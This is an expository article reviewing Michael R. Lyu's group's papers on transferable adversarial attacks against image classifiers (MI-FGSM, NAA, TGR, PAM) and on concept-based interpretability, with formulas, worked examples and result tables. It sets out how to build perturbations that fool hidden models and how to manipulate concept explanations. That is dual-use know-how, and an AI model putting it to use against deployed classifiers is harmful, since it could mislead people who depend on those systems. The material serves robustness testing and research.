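# Michael R. Lyu's earlier deep learning research on transferable adversarial attacks and interpretability

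## Transferable attacks and why a software reliability group studied them

An adversarial example is an input, most often an image, that someone has altered so slightly that a person would usually not notice, but that a machine-learning model misclassifies. Many of these altered images fool more than one model, so an attacker can build one using a model whose internals are visible and then try it, unchanged, on a model whose internals are hidden. Researchers call this a transfer attack. Between 2020 and 2023, Michael R. Lyu, a professor of computer science at the Chinese University of Hong Kong (CUHK), co-wrote several papers on transfer attacks against image classifiers and on which features of an image (patterns that a unit inside the network responds to) those classifiers use.

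### From reliable software to reliable AI

Lyu built his reputation in software reliability engineering, the study of how to measure, predict, prevent and survive software failures. According to his CUHK staff page, *Michael R. Lyu 呂榮聰*, he started the field's international symposium in 1990 and edited its handbook in 1996. In January 2022 he gave a talk, *Software Dependability Modeling with A Data-Driven AI Paradigm*, to a working group on dependable computing. His slides describe dependability as a kind of trustworthiness that a computer system has when "reliance can justifiably be placed on the service it delivers".

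In that talk, AI was a tool for dealing with failures in ordinary software. It had the same role in *Reliability-Driven AIOps for Cloud Resilience*, Lyu's 2021 keynote at the International Conference on Software Engineering (ICSE), where he proposed using machine learning on logs and performance data to detect, diagnose and locate failures in cloud systems. The papers on image classifiers instead study how the neural network itself can fail. Lyu's staff page lists both directions among his interests, as "AI for SE" and "SE for AI" (SE stands for software engineering).

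In his opening slides for the 2022 workshop, Pattabiraman proposed that a dependable AI system must, among other things, not let attackers make it malfunction, and must let users understand how it reached a decision. These two requirements correspond closely to the attack and interpretability papers from Lyu's group, though Lyu's own talk did not cover attacks. Lyu did note on one slide that self-driving cars have a better reliability figure than human drivers, yet people still cannot fully use them, so a single reliability figure is losing its practical significance. Adversarial examples are a clear illustration, because a classifier with excellent accuracy on ordinary photographs can fail on nearly every altered one. Lyu drew a different lesson, about gathering richer data from running systems.

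Other researchers led the image papers, and Weibin Wu is first author of the three earlier ones. *Boosting the Transferability of Adversarial Samples via Attention* (Wu, Su and colleagues, 2020) presents an attack on the features that a classifier weights most heavily. *Towards Global Explanations of Convolutional Neural Networks with Concept Attribution* (Wu, Su and colleagues, 2020) presents an interpretability method that explains a model's decisions through concepts people can name. *Improving the Transferability of Adversarial Samples with Adversarial Transformations* (Wu, Su and colleagues, 2021) presents an attack trained to keep working when the picture is distorted.

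Jianping Zhang is first author of the other three papers. *Improving Adversarial Transferability via Neuron Attribution-Based Attacks* (2022) is by Zhang, Wu and colleagues. *Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Vision Transformers with Token Gradient Regularization* and *Improving the Transferability of Adversarial Samples by Path-Augmented Method*, both from 2023, present attacks by Zhang, Huang and colleagues. Lyu is named last on all three of Zhang's papers and earlier on Wu's. Wu, by then at Sun Yat-sen University, is the corresponding author on Zhang's. The arguments in these papers belong to their teams and are weak evidence of what Lyu personally thinks about AI.

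### How the basic attacks work

A transfer attack involves at least two models. The attacker builds an adversarial example on a source model, or surrogate, whose internals they can see, then uses it to try to fool a target model, or victim, without access to that model's internals. Transferability is how well examples made on one model fool others.

The attacker also has a perturbation budget, ε, which limits how much any pixel value may change. The original picture is x, its correct label is y, and the loss is J(x, y), a number that training reduces and that rises as the model gives the correct label less probability. The gradient ∇ₓJ has one entry for each pixel value, equal to the rate at which the loss changes as that value changes.

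Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced the simplest recipe, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

x_adv = x + ε · sign(∇ₓJ(x, y))

The sign function keeps only the sign of each gradient entry, so each pixel value with a nonzero gradient moves by the full ε in whichever direction raises the loss. The attacker computes the gradient once, on the source model.

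The iterative version (I-FGSM) takes T small steps of size α = ε/T and recomputes the gradient after each:

x_{t+1} = clip( x_t + α · sign(∇ₓJ(x_t, y)) )

Here "clip" pulls any pixel that has strayed further than ε from its original value back to the limit. Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017), in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, added a running memory of earlier gradients, which gives the momentum version (MI-FGSM):

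g_{t+1} = μ · g_t + ∇ₓJ(x_t, y) / ‖∇ₓJ(x_t, y)‖₁

x_{t+1} = clip( x_t + α · sign(g_{t+1}) )

The memory g starts at zero. Dividing each gradient by its ‖·‖₁ norm, the sum of the absolute values of its entries, keeps one step with an unusually large gradient from dominating the others. The decay factor μ sets how much of g carries over to the next step. At μ = 0, the method reduces to I-FGSM. Zhang's experiments use μ = 1, so old gradients keep their full weight.

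### A worked example

A classifier with three inputs can show why an attack transfers or fails to. Suppose it multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results, and outputs "class A" when the total is positive. The source model has weights (2, −1, −0.5) and receives the input (0.5, 0.4, 0.6). Its score is 1.0 − 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.3, so it outputs class A.

To raise the loss, the attacker must lower the score. With ε = 0.1, FGSM subtracts 0.1 from the input value with a positive weight and adds 0.1 to the two with negative weights. The altered input is (0.4, 0.5, 0.7), and its score is 0.8 − 0.5 − 0.35 = −0.05, so the source model no longer classifies it as A. Goodfellow and colleagues pointed out that FGSM is exact for a linear model like this one, meaning that no other change of at most 0.1 per input value would lower the score further.

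Now the attacker gives the same altered input to two targets whose weights played no part in building it.

| Classifier | Weights | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | (2, −1, −0.5) | 0.30 | −0.05 |
| Similar target | (1.5, −1, −0.4) | 0.11 | −0.18 |
| Dissimilar target | (1, −0.2, 0.5) | 0.72 | 0.65 |

The attack changes the similar target's prediction. That model's weights differ from the source's in size but have the same signs, so every input change that lowered the source's score for class A also lowers the target's, and the attack is as damaging as one built on the target itself. The dissimilar target's score for class A barely changes. Changing the first input lowers it by 0.1 and changing the second lowers it by 0.02, but the third input counts in favour of class A in this model, so raising that input increases the score by 0.05.

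The dissimilar target also started with a much higher score, which alone would have kept it in class A, since even an attack built on its own weights could lower the score by only 0.17. To separate the two effects, we can subtract a constant 0.61 from its score so that it starts at 0.11, like the similar target. The transferred attack now lowers the score to 0.04, still class A, while an attack built on its own weights would lower it to −0.06. With equal starting scores, the outcome depends on whether the two models use the same inputs in the same way.

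The change to the third input is a small example of overfitting to the source model. It helps the attack on the source but weakens it on a model that uses that input differently. In their paper on the path-augmented method, Zhang and colleagues describe a common view that treats the source model and the image as the training data for an adversarial example. Transferability then corresponds to generalisation, or how well the example works on models that were not used to make it.

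The changes can be so small because real pictures have far more than three inputs. Goodfellow and colleagues showed that changing each input by ε can shift a linear model's score by ε times the number of inputs times the average size of a weight. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 inputs. Random noise of the same size does much less harm because its effects tend to cancel.

### What overfitting looks like in real networks

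In the toy example, ten small steps would end exactly where one large step does because a linear model's gradient is the same everywhere. In a deep network, the gradient changes along the way, so an iterative attack can end up exploiting peculiarities of the source model.

Dong and colleagues measured the effect on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, with Inception-v3 as the source and Inception-v4 as the target. Both are convolutional neural networks (CNNs), image models built from layers of small learned filters. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, ran the same three attacks from another CNN, ResNet-50. One of their targets was a vision transformer (ViT), an image model that cuts a picture into patches and relates them to one another. The figures are attack success rates, the percentage of adversarial examples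 that the model misclassifies.

| Attack | Inception-v3 (source) | Inception-v4 (target) | ResNet-50 (source) | Inception-v3 (target) | ViT (target) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 72.3 | 28.2 | 49.2 | 32.8 | 11.9 |
| I-FGSM | 100.0 | 22.8 | 99.6 | 17.7 | 7.5 |
| MI-FGSM | 100.0 | 48.8 | 99.9 | 37.4 | 14.5 |

Taking several steps instead of one makes the attack succeed almost every time on the source model but less often on every target model in the table. Dong and colleagues say the one-step attack "underfits" and the iterative one "overfits". Adding momentum keeps the near-perfect success rate on the source and beats the one-step attack on the targets. They attribute this improvement to accumulated gradients, which they say steady the direction of the search and carry it past poor local maxima, points where the loss is higher than anywhere nearby but not high overall. The success rates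 are consistent with this explanation but don't prove it.

Dong and colleagues attribute transferability to the similar decision boundaries that different models learn around a given picture. Goodfellow and colleagues had earlier attributed it to linearity, arguing that modern networks behave much like linear models trained on the same data and so end up with similar weights. *Backpropagating Linearly Improves Transferability of Adversarial Examples* (2020) provides some experimental support for this, since source networks made more linear and then fine-tuned produced examples that transferred better than those from the original network. The CUHK papers emphasize features. In 2022 Zhang and colleagues started from the premise that different networks share their most critical features, so an attack on those features should transfer. These accounts are compatible, and they coincide in the toy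 example, where a shared feature is a weight of the same sign.

### How the group tested its attacks

Zhang's three papers follow nearly the same protocol, so their figures are easier to compare. The researchers drew 1,000 pictures of different categories at random from the ImageNet validation set and checked that the models classified almost all of them correctly before any alteration, so any later misclassification was very probably caused by the attack. They set ε to 16 on the usual scale of 0 to 255, took ten steps of 1.6, and counted any wrong answer as a success. They drew another 1,000 pictures to tune the path-augmented method.

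A budget of 16 is about 6% of the full range. It is also large compared with the best-known early demonstration, in which Goodfellow and colleagues changed GoogLeNet's classification of an image with an alteration the size of the smallest step in an 8-bit image. The papers call their changes "imperceptible", but the budget only caps the change to each pixel and does not measure what people notice.

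The targets included ordinary models and adversarially trained ones, which are trained on adversarial examples to make them harder to fool. In the 2022 paper, adversarial examples generated on Inception-v3 with plain MI-FGSM fooled Inception-v4 41.1% of the time, but fooled the most resistant of the adversarially trained models 8.1% of the time.

Other measurements of the same attack on the same pair of models were higher than that 41.1%. Dong and colleagues had reported 48.8%, and the path-augmented paper, which used their budget and number of steps, reports 44.1%. The gap between 41.1% and 48.8% is larger than chance in drawing 1,000 pictures would readily explain, so the choice of pictures or details of the software probably matter too. A new attack's advantage of four or five points therefore means little when the figures come from different papers, though it is informative within each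 of these papers, where both attacks ran on the same pictures and models.

### Why build attacks at all

The group's papers from 2020 to 2023 give nearly the same reason for studying attacks, which is to find a model's weaknesses before anyone deploys it where mistakes are dangerous. Their usual examples are autonomous driving and medical diagnosis. Wu and colleagues added in 2021 that attacks can prompt better defences, and Zhang and colleagues called finding a network's deficiencies the first step towards making it more robust. Dong and colleagues had justified their attack in much the same way in 2017, so these reasons are not specific to a reliability group.

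The reason does explain why a stronger attack is useful to a tester. Inception-v4 withstands more than three quarters of the examples that I-FGSM makes on Inception-v3, but only about half of those that MI-FGSM makes. Testing with I-FGSM alone would therefore make the model look more robust than it is. A low success rate may reflect a robust model or a poor attack, and a tester can distinguish the two only by using better attacks.

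It explains less well why the attack should be a *transfer* attack. A developer checking a model before release can see its internals and attack it directly, with success rates near 100% for an undefended network. Lyu and his co-authors argue that real attackers mostly lack such access, and that the main alternative, sending the target many trial inputs and studying its replies, takes more resources and is easier to detect. A transfer attack therefore estimates how exposed a model is to outsiders. It may also suit some testers, because people who test machine-learning systems often cannot see the internals either, as the software-testing researcher Lionel Briand observed at the 2022 workshop where Lyu spoke, according to Ceccarelli's summary of the session.

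Briand also objected to adversarial attacks in general, saying that they are not realistic and that researchers should look for natural inputs that cause failures. He seems right about accidents. Rain or glare will not make 150,000 pixel changes that follow the sign of a gradient, so a success rate at ε = 16 does not estimate how often a deployed classifier will fail without an attacker. The objection is weaker for deliberate attacks, because an attacker can make those changes, at least when they control the digital image.

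## Attacks that show which features a classifier relies on

The toy classifier's weights show which inputs it relies on. A deep network's features are harder to identify because the network learns them in its middle layers and nobody labels them. An attacker who wants to damage the important features must first estimate which ones they are, and that estimate is a kind of explanation of the model. Two of the CUHK group's papers use explanations to improve attacks, and a third uses an attack to explain a model.

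### Attacking the attention map

Each filter in a CNN layer produces a feature map, a grid of numbers that records how strongly the filter's pattern appears at each place in the image. Wu and colleagues designed their 2020 attack to first corrupt the critical features that many architectures are likely to use, so that the attack would overfit less to the source model. They found those features with what they call model attention, a map of how strongly the features at each place support the predicted class. It is unrelated to the attention mechanism in transformers.

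Gu, Jia and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples Across Deep Neural Networks*, restate the calculation. Let A_k^c be feature map c in layer k, and f(x)[t] the model's output for class t. The weight of a feature map is its average gradient:

α_k^c[t] = (1/Z) · Σ_m Σ_n ∂f(x)[t] / ∂A_k^c[m, n]

Here m and n run over the positions in the grid and Z is the number of positions. A large positive weight means that a stronger response from this filter would raise the score for class t. The attack then adds up the weighted maps:

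H_k^t(x) = ReLU( Σ_c α_k^c[t] · A_k^c )

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Suppose t is "zebra" and a layer has a stripe filter with weight 0.5 and a water filter with weight −0.3. Where the stripe filter responds at 4 and the water filter at 1, the map's value is 0.5 × 4 − 0.3 × 1 = 1.7. Where only the water filter responds, the sum is negative, so the map's value is 0.

Finally, the attacker looks for the altered picture, within the budget, that maximises

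J(x_adv, t) + λ · Σ_k ‖H_k^t(x_adv) − H_k^t(x)‖²

The first term is the usual loss. The second grows as the attention map moves away from the original, whether the attack erases the evidence on the zebra or creates false evidence elsewhere, and λ sets its weight. If the attack begins from the unaltered picture, the two maps are identical at first, so the second term's gradient is zero and the first step follows only the usual loss.

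On ImageNet classifiers, Wu and colleagues report that this attack beat the leading earlier attacks on both the source model and hidden target models. Another group had much the same idea that year. *Universal Adversarial Attack on Attention and the Resulting Dataset DAmageNet* (2020) describes attention as a property that networks commonly share, and reports that replacing the usual loss with an attention loss significantly improved transfer. Only the loss had to change, so the improvement is fairly good evidence that attention is a useful target.

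### One perturbation for a whole class

An attention map explains a model's decision on a single picture. In their other 2020 paper, Wu and colleagues wanted a global explanation, which covers the model's decisions on a whole category of pictures. They objected that existing methods either attributed decisions to each input separately or relied on local approximations of the model. Their alternative, Attacking for Interpretability (AfI), works in two stages.

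The first stage is a feature occlusion analysis. For each class, the researchers learn one pattern of pixel changes, a "global feature occluder", that they can add to any picture of that class. If a single pattern makes the model misclassify most pictures of figs, including pictures that weren't used to learn the pattern, it has probably disturbed features that the model uses for figs in general. AfI uses this analysis to derive how important different features are to the class.

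Wu and colleagues tested the occluders by their effects because checking every internal neuron would have taken too much computation. They used 100 random ImageNet classes and three CNNs, with the ImageNet validation set as unseen pictures. They applied each occluder first to its own class and then to pictures from the other 99. The figures below show percentage accuracy on the unseen pictures.

| Model | No occluder | Matching occluder | Another class's occluder |
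|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 77.6 | 16.6 | 55.9 |
| GoogLeNet | 74.9 | 26.1 | 56.6 |
| VGG-16 | 73.6 | 16.2 | 50.4 |

The matching occluders reduce accuracy to 9 or 10% on the training pictures for all three models, and most of that effect carries over to new pictures. The gap is largest for GoogLeNet, whose accuracy is 9.1% on the training pictures and 26.1% on new ones, so its occluders had fitted their training pictures somewhat more closely.

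The last column shows that another class's occluder still lowers a model's accuracy by 18 to 23 percentage points, more than a third of the drop caused by the matching one, so the occluders are only partly class-specific. Wu and colleagues suggest that similar classes share some critical feature detectors, and point out that ImageNet often requires fine distinctions, such as between great white sharks and tiger sharks. That is plausible, but an occluder might also damage low-level features that nearly every class needs, and averages over 99 classes cannot separate the two explanations. If Wu and colleagues are right, a shark occluder should reduce accuracy much more on other sharks than on teapots.

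It is also difficult to infer a feature's importance from an attack, since a small perturbation may succeed either because the model relies heavily on that feature or because the feature is unusually easy to disturb. Wu and colleagues observe that feature detectors, unlike human vision, are susceptible to structured noise, and that the occluders barely affect what a person sees and need not match regions that people find meaningful.

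An occluder on its own explains little to a reader, so AfI needs a second stage. The user chooses concepts, and the method converts feature importance into concept importance through purpose-built semantic tasks. Presumably, if the features a network uses to classify zebras also help it recognise stripes, then stripes matter to that classification. Wu and colleagues report that AfI estimates concept importance more accurately than existing methods.

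### A better estimate of each neuron's importance

By 2022 several attacks targeted a network's middle layers, but Zhang and colleagues thought most were poorly targeted within those layers. One attack, NRDM, treats every neuron as equally important and distorts the layer as much as possible. This also weakens neurons that count against the correct class, which an attacker would rather strengthen. FDA separates supporting from opposing neurons but weights them all equally. FIA, the best earlier attack, multiplies each neuron's activation by a gradient, but Zhang and colleagues objected that gradients can saturate.

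Saturation is easiest to see with one neuron. Suppose the output rises one for one with the neuron's activation until the activation reaches 1, then stays flat. At an activation of 2 the gradient is zero, so the neuron looks irrelevant, although switching it off would lower the output from 1 to 0. The average gradient over the path from 0 to 2 is 0.5. Multiplying it by the change in activation, 2, gives the neuron's true contribution, 1.

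The neuron attribution-based attack (NAA) applies this idea to a whole layer. It starts from a black picture x′ and brightens it in n equal steps until it becomes the real picture x. Let F be the model's output and y_j the activation of neuron j. The exact attribution adds up the effects that run from each pixel i through the neuron to the output:

A_j = Σ_i (x_i − x′_i) · ∫₀¹ (∂F/∂y_j) · (∂y_j/∂x_i) dα

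The gradients are those at the picture x′ + α(x − x′). The attributions of all neurons in a layer add up to the change in output between the black picture x′ and the real picture x. Calculating them takes a lot of computation because the second factor needs a separate gradient for each neuron, nearly a million at every step along the path.

Zhang and colleagues avoid this by assuming that the two factors have zero covariance along the path. The average of their product then equals the product of their averages, and the formula shrinks to

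A_j ≈ (y_j − y′_j) · (1/n) Σ_m ∂F/∂y_j(x_m)

Here y′_j is the neuron's activation on the black picture and x_m is the picture after m steps. Each step needs one gradient computation, and the experiments used 30 steps. The attack computes the average gradients once, then alters the picture to reduce the sum of the attributions. This suppresses neurons that support the correct class and boosts those that oppose it.

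The assumption is hard to defend as a description of a network. Zhang and colleagues say that the layers before and after the chosen one are independent in most traditional models, but both parts are trained together and respond to the same brightening picture. They also argue that the assumption helps attacks transfer, because an attack that exploits links between the source model's early and late layers would overfit to that model. A comparison with the exact attribution would test this argument, but they offer only the successful transfer from Inception-v3 to Inception-v4 as partial support.

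All the attacks in the comparison used momentum and the same perturbation budget of 16, so the differences come from what each one is designed to damage. The table gives success rates for adversarial examples made on Inception-v3. The last column is for the adversarially trained model that was hardest to fool with these examples.

| Attack | How it weights neurons | Inception-v4 | ResNet-v2-152 | Most resistant target |
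|---|---|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM | Attacks the output only | 41.1 | 32.7 | 8.1 |
| NRDM | All equal | 61.3 | 50.8 | 5.1 |
| FDA | By sign only | 42.9 | 35.4 | 2.3 |
| FIA | Activation × averaged gradient | 83.2 | 71.6 | 20.0 |
| NAA | Path-based attribution | 85.0 | 77.1 | 31.5 |

Attacking a middle layer doesn't by itself help against the most resistant target, where NRDM and FDA do worse than plain MI-FGSM. The large improvement came with estimating how much each feature matters, which FIA already did. FIA also averages its gradients over copies of the picture with random parts dropped, so it was less affected by saturation than the objection suggests. NAA's advantage over FIA on ordinary hidden targets is small, about 3 points on average over the four source models, but it is about 10.5 points on adversarially trained targets.

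Adding random distortions of the picture to every attack raised most success rates. Zhang and colleagues reported an average margin of 10.7 points for NAA in that test, although the figures in their table give an average margin over FIA of 8.3 points across all hidden targets. Against seven other defences, including picture compression and random noise, NAA with distortions succeeded 57.9% of the time and FIA 52.0%.

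In a follow-up experiment, attacking deep layers worked best on the source model, but attacking middle layers transferred best to other models. Zhang and colleagues believe that shallow layers hold low-level features with little influence on the output, and that attacks on deep layers overfit to the source model. In a second experiment, they tried exaggerating or compressing the attributions, and favouring supporting neurons over opposing ones. Attacks transferred best when they left the attributions unmodified and counted both kinds of neuron equally.

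*Enhancing the Transferability via Feature-Momentum Adversarial Attack* (He, Li and colleagues, 2022) criticised feature attacks for keeping their importance weights fixed while the picture changes. A feature that mattered at the start may matter much less after five steps. The same criticism applies to NAA, which computes its average gradients on the unaltered picture and never updates them. Wang and colleagues reported that attacks transferred substantially better when the weights were updated along the way than with FIA's fixed weights.

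### Do other models rely on the same features?

The attention-based attack and NAA both rely on the assumption that features important to the source model also matter to the target model. Their success supports this assumption only indirectly, because the experiments count any wrong answer as a success, and two models can both misclassify a picture without having used its features in the same way. Gu and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Waseda and others, who found that even similar models can make different mistakes on the same adversarial example, whatever the size of the perturbation.

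A more direct check is to compare which parts of a picture different models use. Gu and colleagues report that Dong and others did this in 2019 and found that the regions differ, especially when one of the models is adversarially trained. This fits NAA's success rate, which falls from 85.0% on Inception-v4 to 31.5% on the most resistant target. But adversarial training also makes a model harder to fool in general, so either the different regions or this general resistance could explain the fall, as with the dissimilar target in the toy example.

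Against an adversarially trained Inception-ResNet-v2 ensemble, which is a resistant target, NAA succeeds 47.5% of the time when the attack is built on an ordinary Inception-ResNet-v2, 46.7% on ResNet-v2-152, 31.5% on Inception-v3 and 30.8% on Inception-v4. The target is the same in all four cases, so the choice of source model changes the success rate by up to 17 points. Shared architecture doesn't fully explain the difference, because ResNet-v2-152 does almost as well as the ordinary Inception-ResNet-v2. Some important features seem to be shared across models, while others are specific to one model or a few. Wang and colleagues reach a similar view in their 2026 benchmark, where the best attack of this kind suppresses features specific to the source model and amplifies the transferable ones.

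### Explanations that an attacker can change

Most work on concepts in image models starts from a different method, Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV), which Kim and others published in 2018. The user supplies example pictures of a concept, such as stripes, along with unrelated pictures. A simple linear classifier learns to separate the two groups by their activations in one layer, and the direction at right angles to its boundary becomes the concept vector v. For a picture x, the sensitivity of class k to the concept is

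S = ∇h_k(a(x)) · v

where a(x) is the layer's activations and h_k computes the class score from them. A positive value means that moving the activations towards "stripes" would raise the score for, say, "zebra".

The explanation depends on a small set of example pictures. *Making Corgis Important for Honeycomb Classification* (Brown and Kvinge, 2023) showed that an attacker who can alter those pictures can choose the explanation. The attack changed each concept picture by at most 8 on the 0 to 255 scale, half the limit for the transfer attacks above, so that the picture's activations moved towards the average of another group. It did not change the classifier or the zebra photographs. Moving the stripe pictures towards unrelated photographs made stripes look unimportant for recognising zebras, and moving corgi pictures towards a honeycomb texture made corgis look important for recognising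 honeycombs.

The strength of the effect varied with the class, the concept and the layer. Stripe pictures altered using an Inception model also significantly lowered the stripe score in MobileNetV2, another CNN, and in all but one of the vision transformer blocks tested. This independently supports the idea that different networks share features, because the attack shifted how the models represented a concept without targeting their predictions. Random noise on the concept pictures also changed the scores, so an explanation could go wrong even without an attacker.

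Brown and Kvinge tested TCAV and a visualisation method that also uses concept vectors, but they did not test AfI. Altered concept pictures would not affect AfI's first stage, because its occluders come from pictures of the class. The second stage uses concepts that the user defines, and may be vulnerable if its semantic tasks learn from example pictures in a similar way.

### Concept attribution from 2024 to 2026

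TCAV's usual score counts only how often the sensitivity is positive, so grass and dimples could score the same for "golf ball" even if dimples contribute far more. *Visual-TCAV* (De Santis, Campi and colleagues, 2024) measures the size of the contribution by multiplying activations by gradients averaged along a path, which is nearly the same calculation that NAA uses to choose its targets. NAA's path brightens the picture from black, whereas Visual-TCAV's scales up the layer's activations from zero. Visual-TCAV then weights the result by how closely each feature map matches the concept and by where the concept appears in the picture. In a controlled experiment with a known answer, its scores matched that answer better than TCAV's did.

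Visual-TCAV still needs a person to name each concept and collect examples. Sparse autoencoders, networks that learn to break activations into simpler parts, can find features without that help, but De Santis and colleagues note that these networks often miss concepts that matter for the task.

*ConEx* (Elisha, Barkan and colleagues, 2026) automates the search differently. It proposes attributes for each class in words, uses a segmentation model to find them in pictures, and keeps those that appear often enough and cover enough of the object. It builds concept vectors from the cut-out regions because whole pictures mix the concept with its background. To measure a concept's effect on a prediction, it blanks out the regions where the concept appears and records how far the class probability falls. AfI also uses occlusion, but *ConEx* applies it to parts of a picture that a person can recognise.

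Elisha and colleagues report better results than earlier methods on faithfulness to the model and concept quality. They compute each concept vector as the difference between two averages, which they describe as more robust to perturbations than training a classifier. But averaging doesn't obviously protect against Brown and Kvinge's attack, which moves every example towards the same point and so would move the average too.

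Neither *Visual-TCAV* nor *ConEx* includes AfI in its review of earlier methods, and both treat TCAV as the starting point. ConEx can estimate which concepts matter overall to a vision transformer's classes, but Elisha and colleagues leave open how to show where in a given picture the transformer has used them.

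## Two image attacks from 2023 and later tests of them

The two attacks that Zhang and colleagues published in 2023 use the classifier's ordinary loss, rather than estimating which features matter and attacking those, as NAA did. Both try to get a gradient from that loss that is less specific to the source model. Token gradient regularization (TGR) edits the gradient inside a vision transformer, while the path-augmented method (PAM) computes gradients on altered copies of the image.

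### Removing extreme gradients inside a transformer

A standard vision transformer splits a 224-by-224-pixel image into 196 patches, or tokens, and passes them through a stack of blocks. The first part of each block, attention, computes a query, a key and a value from every token. It compares queries with keys to make an attention map, a table of how much each token should draw on every other, and uses the map to mix the values. The second part, a small network called an MLP, then processes each token separately. Skip connections also carry the tokens past both parts unchanged.

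An attacker works out how to change the pixels by computing gradients backwards through these blocks. TGR edits these gradients at three places in each block: the attention map, the query-key-value step (QKV) and the MLP. It first multiplies them by 0.25 at the attention map and the MLP, and by 0.75 at QKV. Then, for each channel (one position in the tokens' lists of numbers) at QKV and the MLP, it sets the highest and lowest token gradients to zero. In the attention map, it zeroes the whole row and column of each extreme entry. Zhang and colleagues say they rank gradients by magnitude, but zeroing the smallest magnitude would change almost nothing, so "lowest" presumably means most negative.

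The shrinking gives more weight to the part of the gradient that passes through the skip connections, because that part stays at full size. Shrinking the whole gradient equally would have no effect, because the attack uses only the sign of the final result.

For example, if four tokens contribute 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 and −2.0 to the gradient of one pixel, the sum is −1.4 and the attack darkens the pixel. Zeroing the highest and lowest contributions changes the sum to 0.3, so the attack brightens the pixel instead. This helps if the −2.0 is peculiar to the source model, but hurts if other models share it.

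Zhang and colleagues assume that extreme gradients are usually peculiar to the source model. They say that high variance among the gradients inside the network makes an attack overfit to that model and get stuck in poor local maxima. This assumption is in slight tension with NAA, which gave the most weight to the neurons with the largest attributions, though an attribution depends on a neuron's activation as well as its gradient.

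### Does lower variance explain the transfer?

The main earlier attack based on this idea was variance tuning, which works on the gradient at the input. Wang and colleagues define its "variance" as the difference between the average gradient around a picture and the gradient at the picture itself:

V(x) = average of ∇J(x′, y) over pictures x′ near x − ∇J(x, y)

The attack adds V to the gradient before the momentum step, which pulls the gradient towards the neighbourhood average. Zhang and colleagues objected that this leaves the variance inside the network high. They measured this variance on 100 images, using the transformer ViT-B/16 as the source. The table shows their measurements alongside average success rates calculated from their results for the same source.

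| Attack | Mean gradient variance | 7 hidden transformers | 4 ordinary CNNs | 3 adversarially trained CNNs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Momentum | 38.7 | 49.9 | 29.0 | 19.5 |
| Variance tuning | 19.1 | 62.4 | 41.3 | 29.0 |
| TGR | 4.4 | 69.8 | 42.7 | 29.3 |

With momentum alone, gradient variance grows from 7.5 in the deepest third of the network to 70.9 in the third nearest the pixels. With TGR, it grows only from 1.7 to 6.6. Some of this reduction is automatic, since multiplying gradients by 0.25 divides their variance by 16. The measurement confirms that TGR reduces variance as intended, but it is weak evidence that variance was the problem.

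The success rates are better evidence, though mixed. Variance tuning halves the variance and gains about 12 points on both transformers and ordinary CNNs. TGR then removes more than three quarters of the remaining variance and gains another 7 points on transformers, but almost nothing on CNNs. If variance were the main obstacle to transfer, such a large further cut should have helped on CNNs too.

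Zhang and colleagues report that TGR beat the best earlier attack by 8.8 points on transformers and 6.2 on CNNs across all four source transformers. These figures match its average lead over Pay No Attention (PNA), an attack that blocks all gradients through the attention maps. The lead on transformers ranged from 5.6 points with CaiT-S/24 as the source to 14.8 with PiT-B. When every attack also used a random subset of patches at each step, TGR's average lead fell to 4.9 points.

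In an ablation, the researchers switched parts of the method on and off to see which ones improved the results. With ViT-B/16 as the source, average success on transformers was 56.2% with no regularization and 73.6% with all three parts. Regularizing only the attention map gave 67.4%, only QKV 64.1%, and only the MLP 57.3%. These averages include ViT-B/16 itself, which every version presumably fools nearly every time, so the gain on hidden transformers is larger than the difference in averages.

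PNA also averages 67.4% on these eight models. Shrinking and trimming the attention gradients therefore worked about as well as discarding them, and TGR's lead over PNA came from treating the other two parts as well. Treating the MLP adds 1.1 points by itself but 3.9 when the other two parts are already treated.

The component test turns the shrinking and the zeroing on or off together, so it can't separate their effects. Another test, which varied the number of extreme tokens removed, suggests that the zeroing matters. Success rose sharply when the number removed from each end went from zero to one, and fell once it passed three. Zhang and colleagues attribute the fall to too much distortion of the original gradient.

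Zhang and colleagues also adapted TGR to a CNN source, ResNet-v2-152, by regularizing the gradients of its feature maps. It had a higher success rate than variance tuning on ordinary targets (67.6% against 58.6% on Inception-ResNet-v2) but a lower one on adversarially trained targets (29.7% against 33.4% on an Inception-v3 ensemble, and 17.2% against 21.5% on Inception-ResNet-v2). They call the two attacks similar overall and note that they did not design TGR for CNNs.

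### From one line of pictures to eight

PAM grew out of an analysis of the scale-invariant method (SIM), an earlier attack that averages the gradient over m fainter copies of the picture:

ḡ = (1/m) · Σ_i ∇J(x/2^i, y), for i = 0, 1, …, m − 1

The first copy is the picture itself, the second has half its pixel values, the third a quarter. Zhang and colleagues pointed out that

x/2^i = (1/2^i) · x + (1 − 1/2^i) · 0

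Each copy is a weighted mixture of the picture and an all-zero picture, so the copies lie on a straight line between the two. Pixel values run from −1 to 1 after preprocessing, which makes the all-zero picture a uniform mid-grey. Another attack, Admix, first mixes in a little of a picture from another category, then makes its copies along the line from that mixture to grey.

Zhang and colleagues objected that one line gives little variety and that its far end contains almost nothing of the original picture. To add variety, PAM draws lines to other plain colours. Setting each of the red, green and blue channels to −1, 0 or 1 gives 27 candidates, including black, white and SIM's grey. The researchers attacked along each line separately on 1,000 development pictures, ranked the colours by average transfer, and kept the best eight. Using more lines kept raising success but also took more computation.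 Replacing grey with the top-ranked colour improved SIM by more than a point on average without extra computation.

They call this a greedy search, but it scores each colour alone and does not check whether the eight complement one another. They also do not name the models they used for the ranking. If these included the later targets, PAM's colours were partly tuned to the models it was tested on, though with different pictures.

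For the second fault, they trained a five-layer network to predict how far along each line the picture can go before a classifier stops recognising it. For a picture x and a colour x′, the network outputs a number r between 0 and 1 and forms the mixture r · x′ + (1 − r) · x. Training pushes r towards the point where the classifier is equally confident in the correct label and its strongest rival. PAM then computes gradients on the pictures

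(1/2^i) · x + (1 − 1/2^i) · r · x′

In this formula, r does not make the line stop partway. When x′ is zero, as in SIM, r multiplies zero and has no effect. For other colours, r mutes the colour at the end of the line, but the original picture fades just as fast. At i = 3 the original picture's weight is an eighth whatever r is, but it would be about 0.56 if the line stopped halfway.

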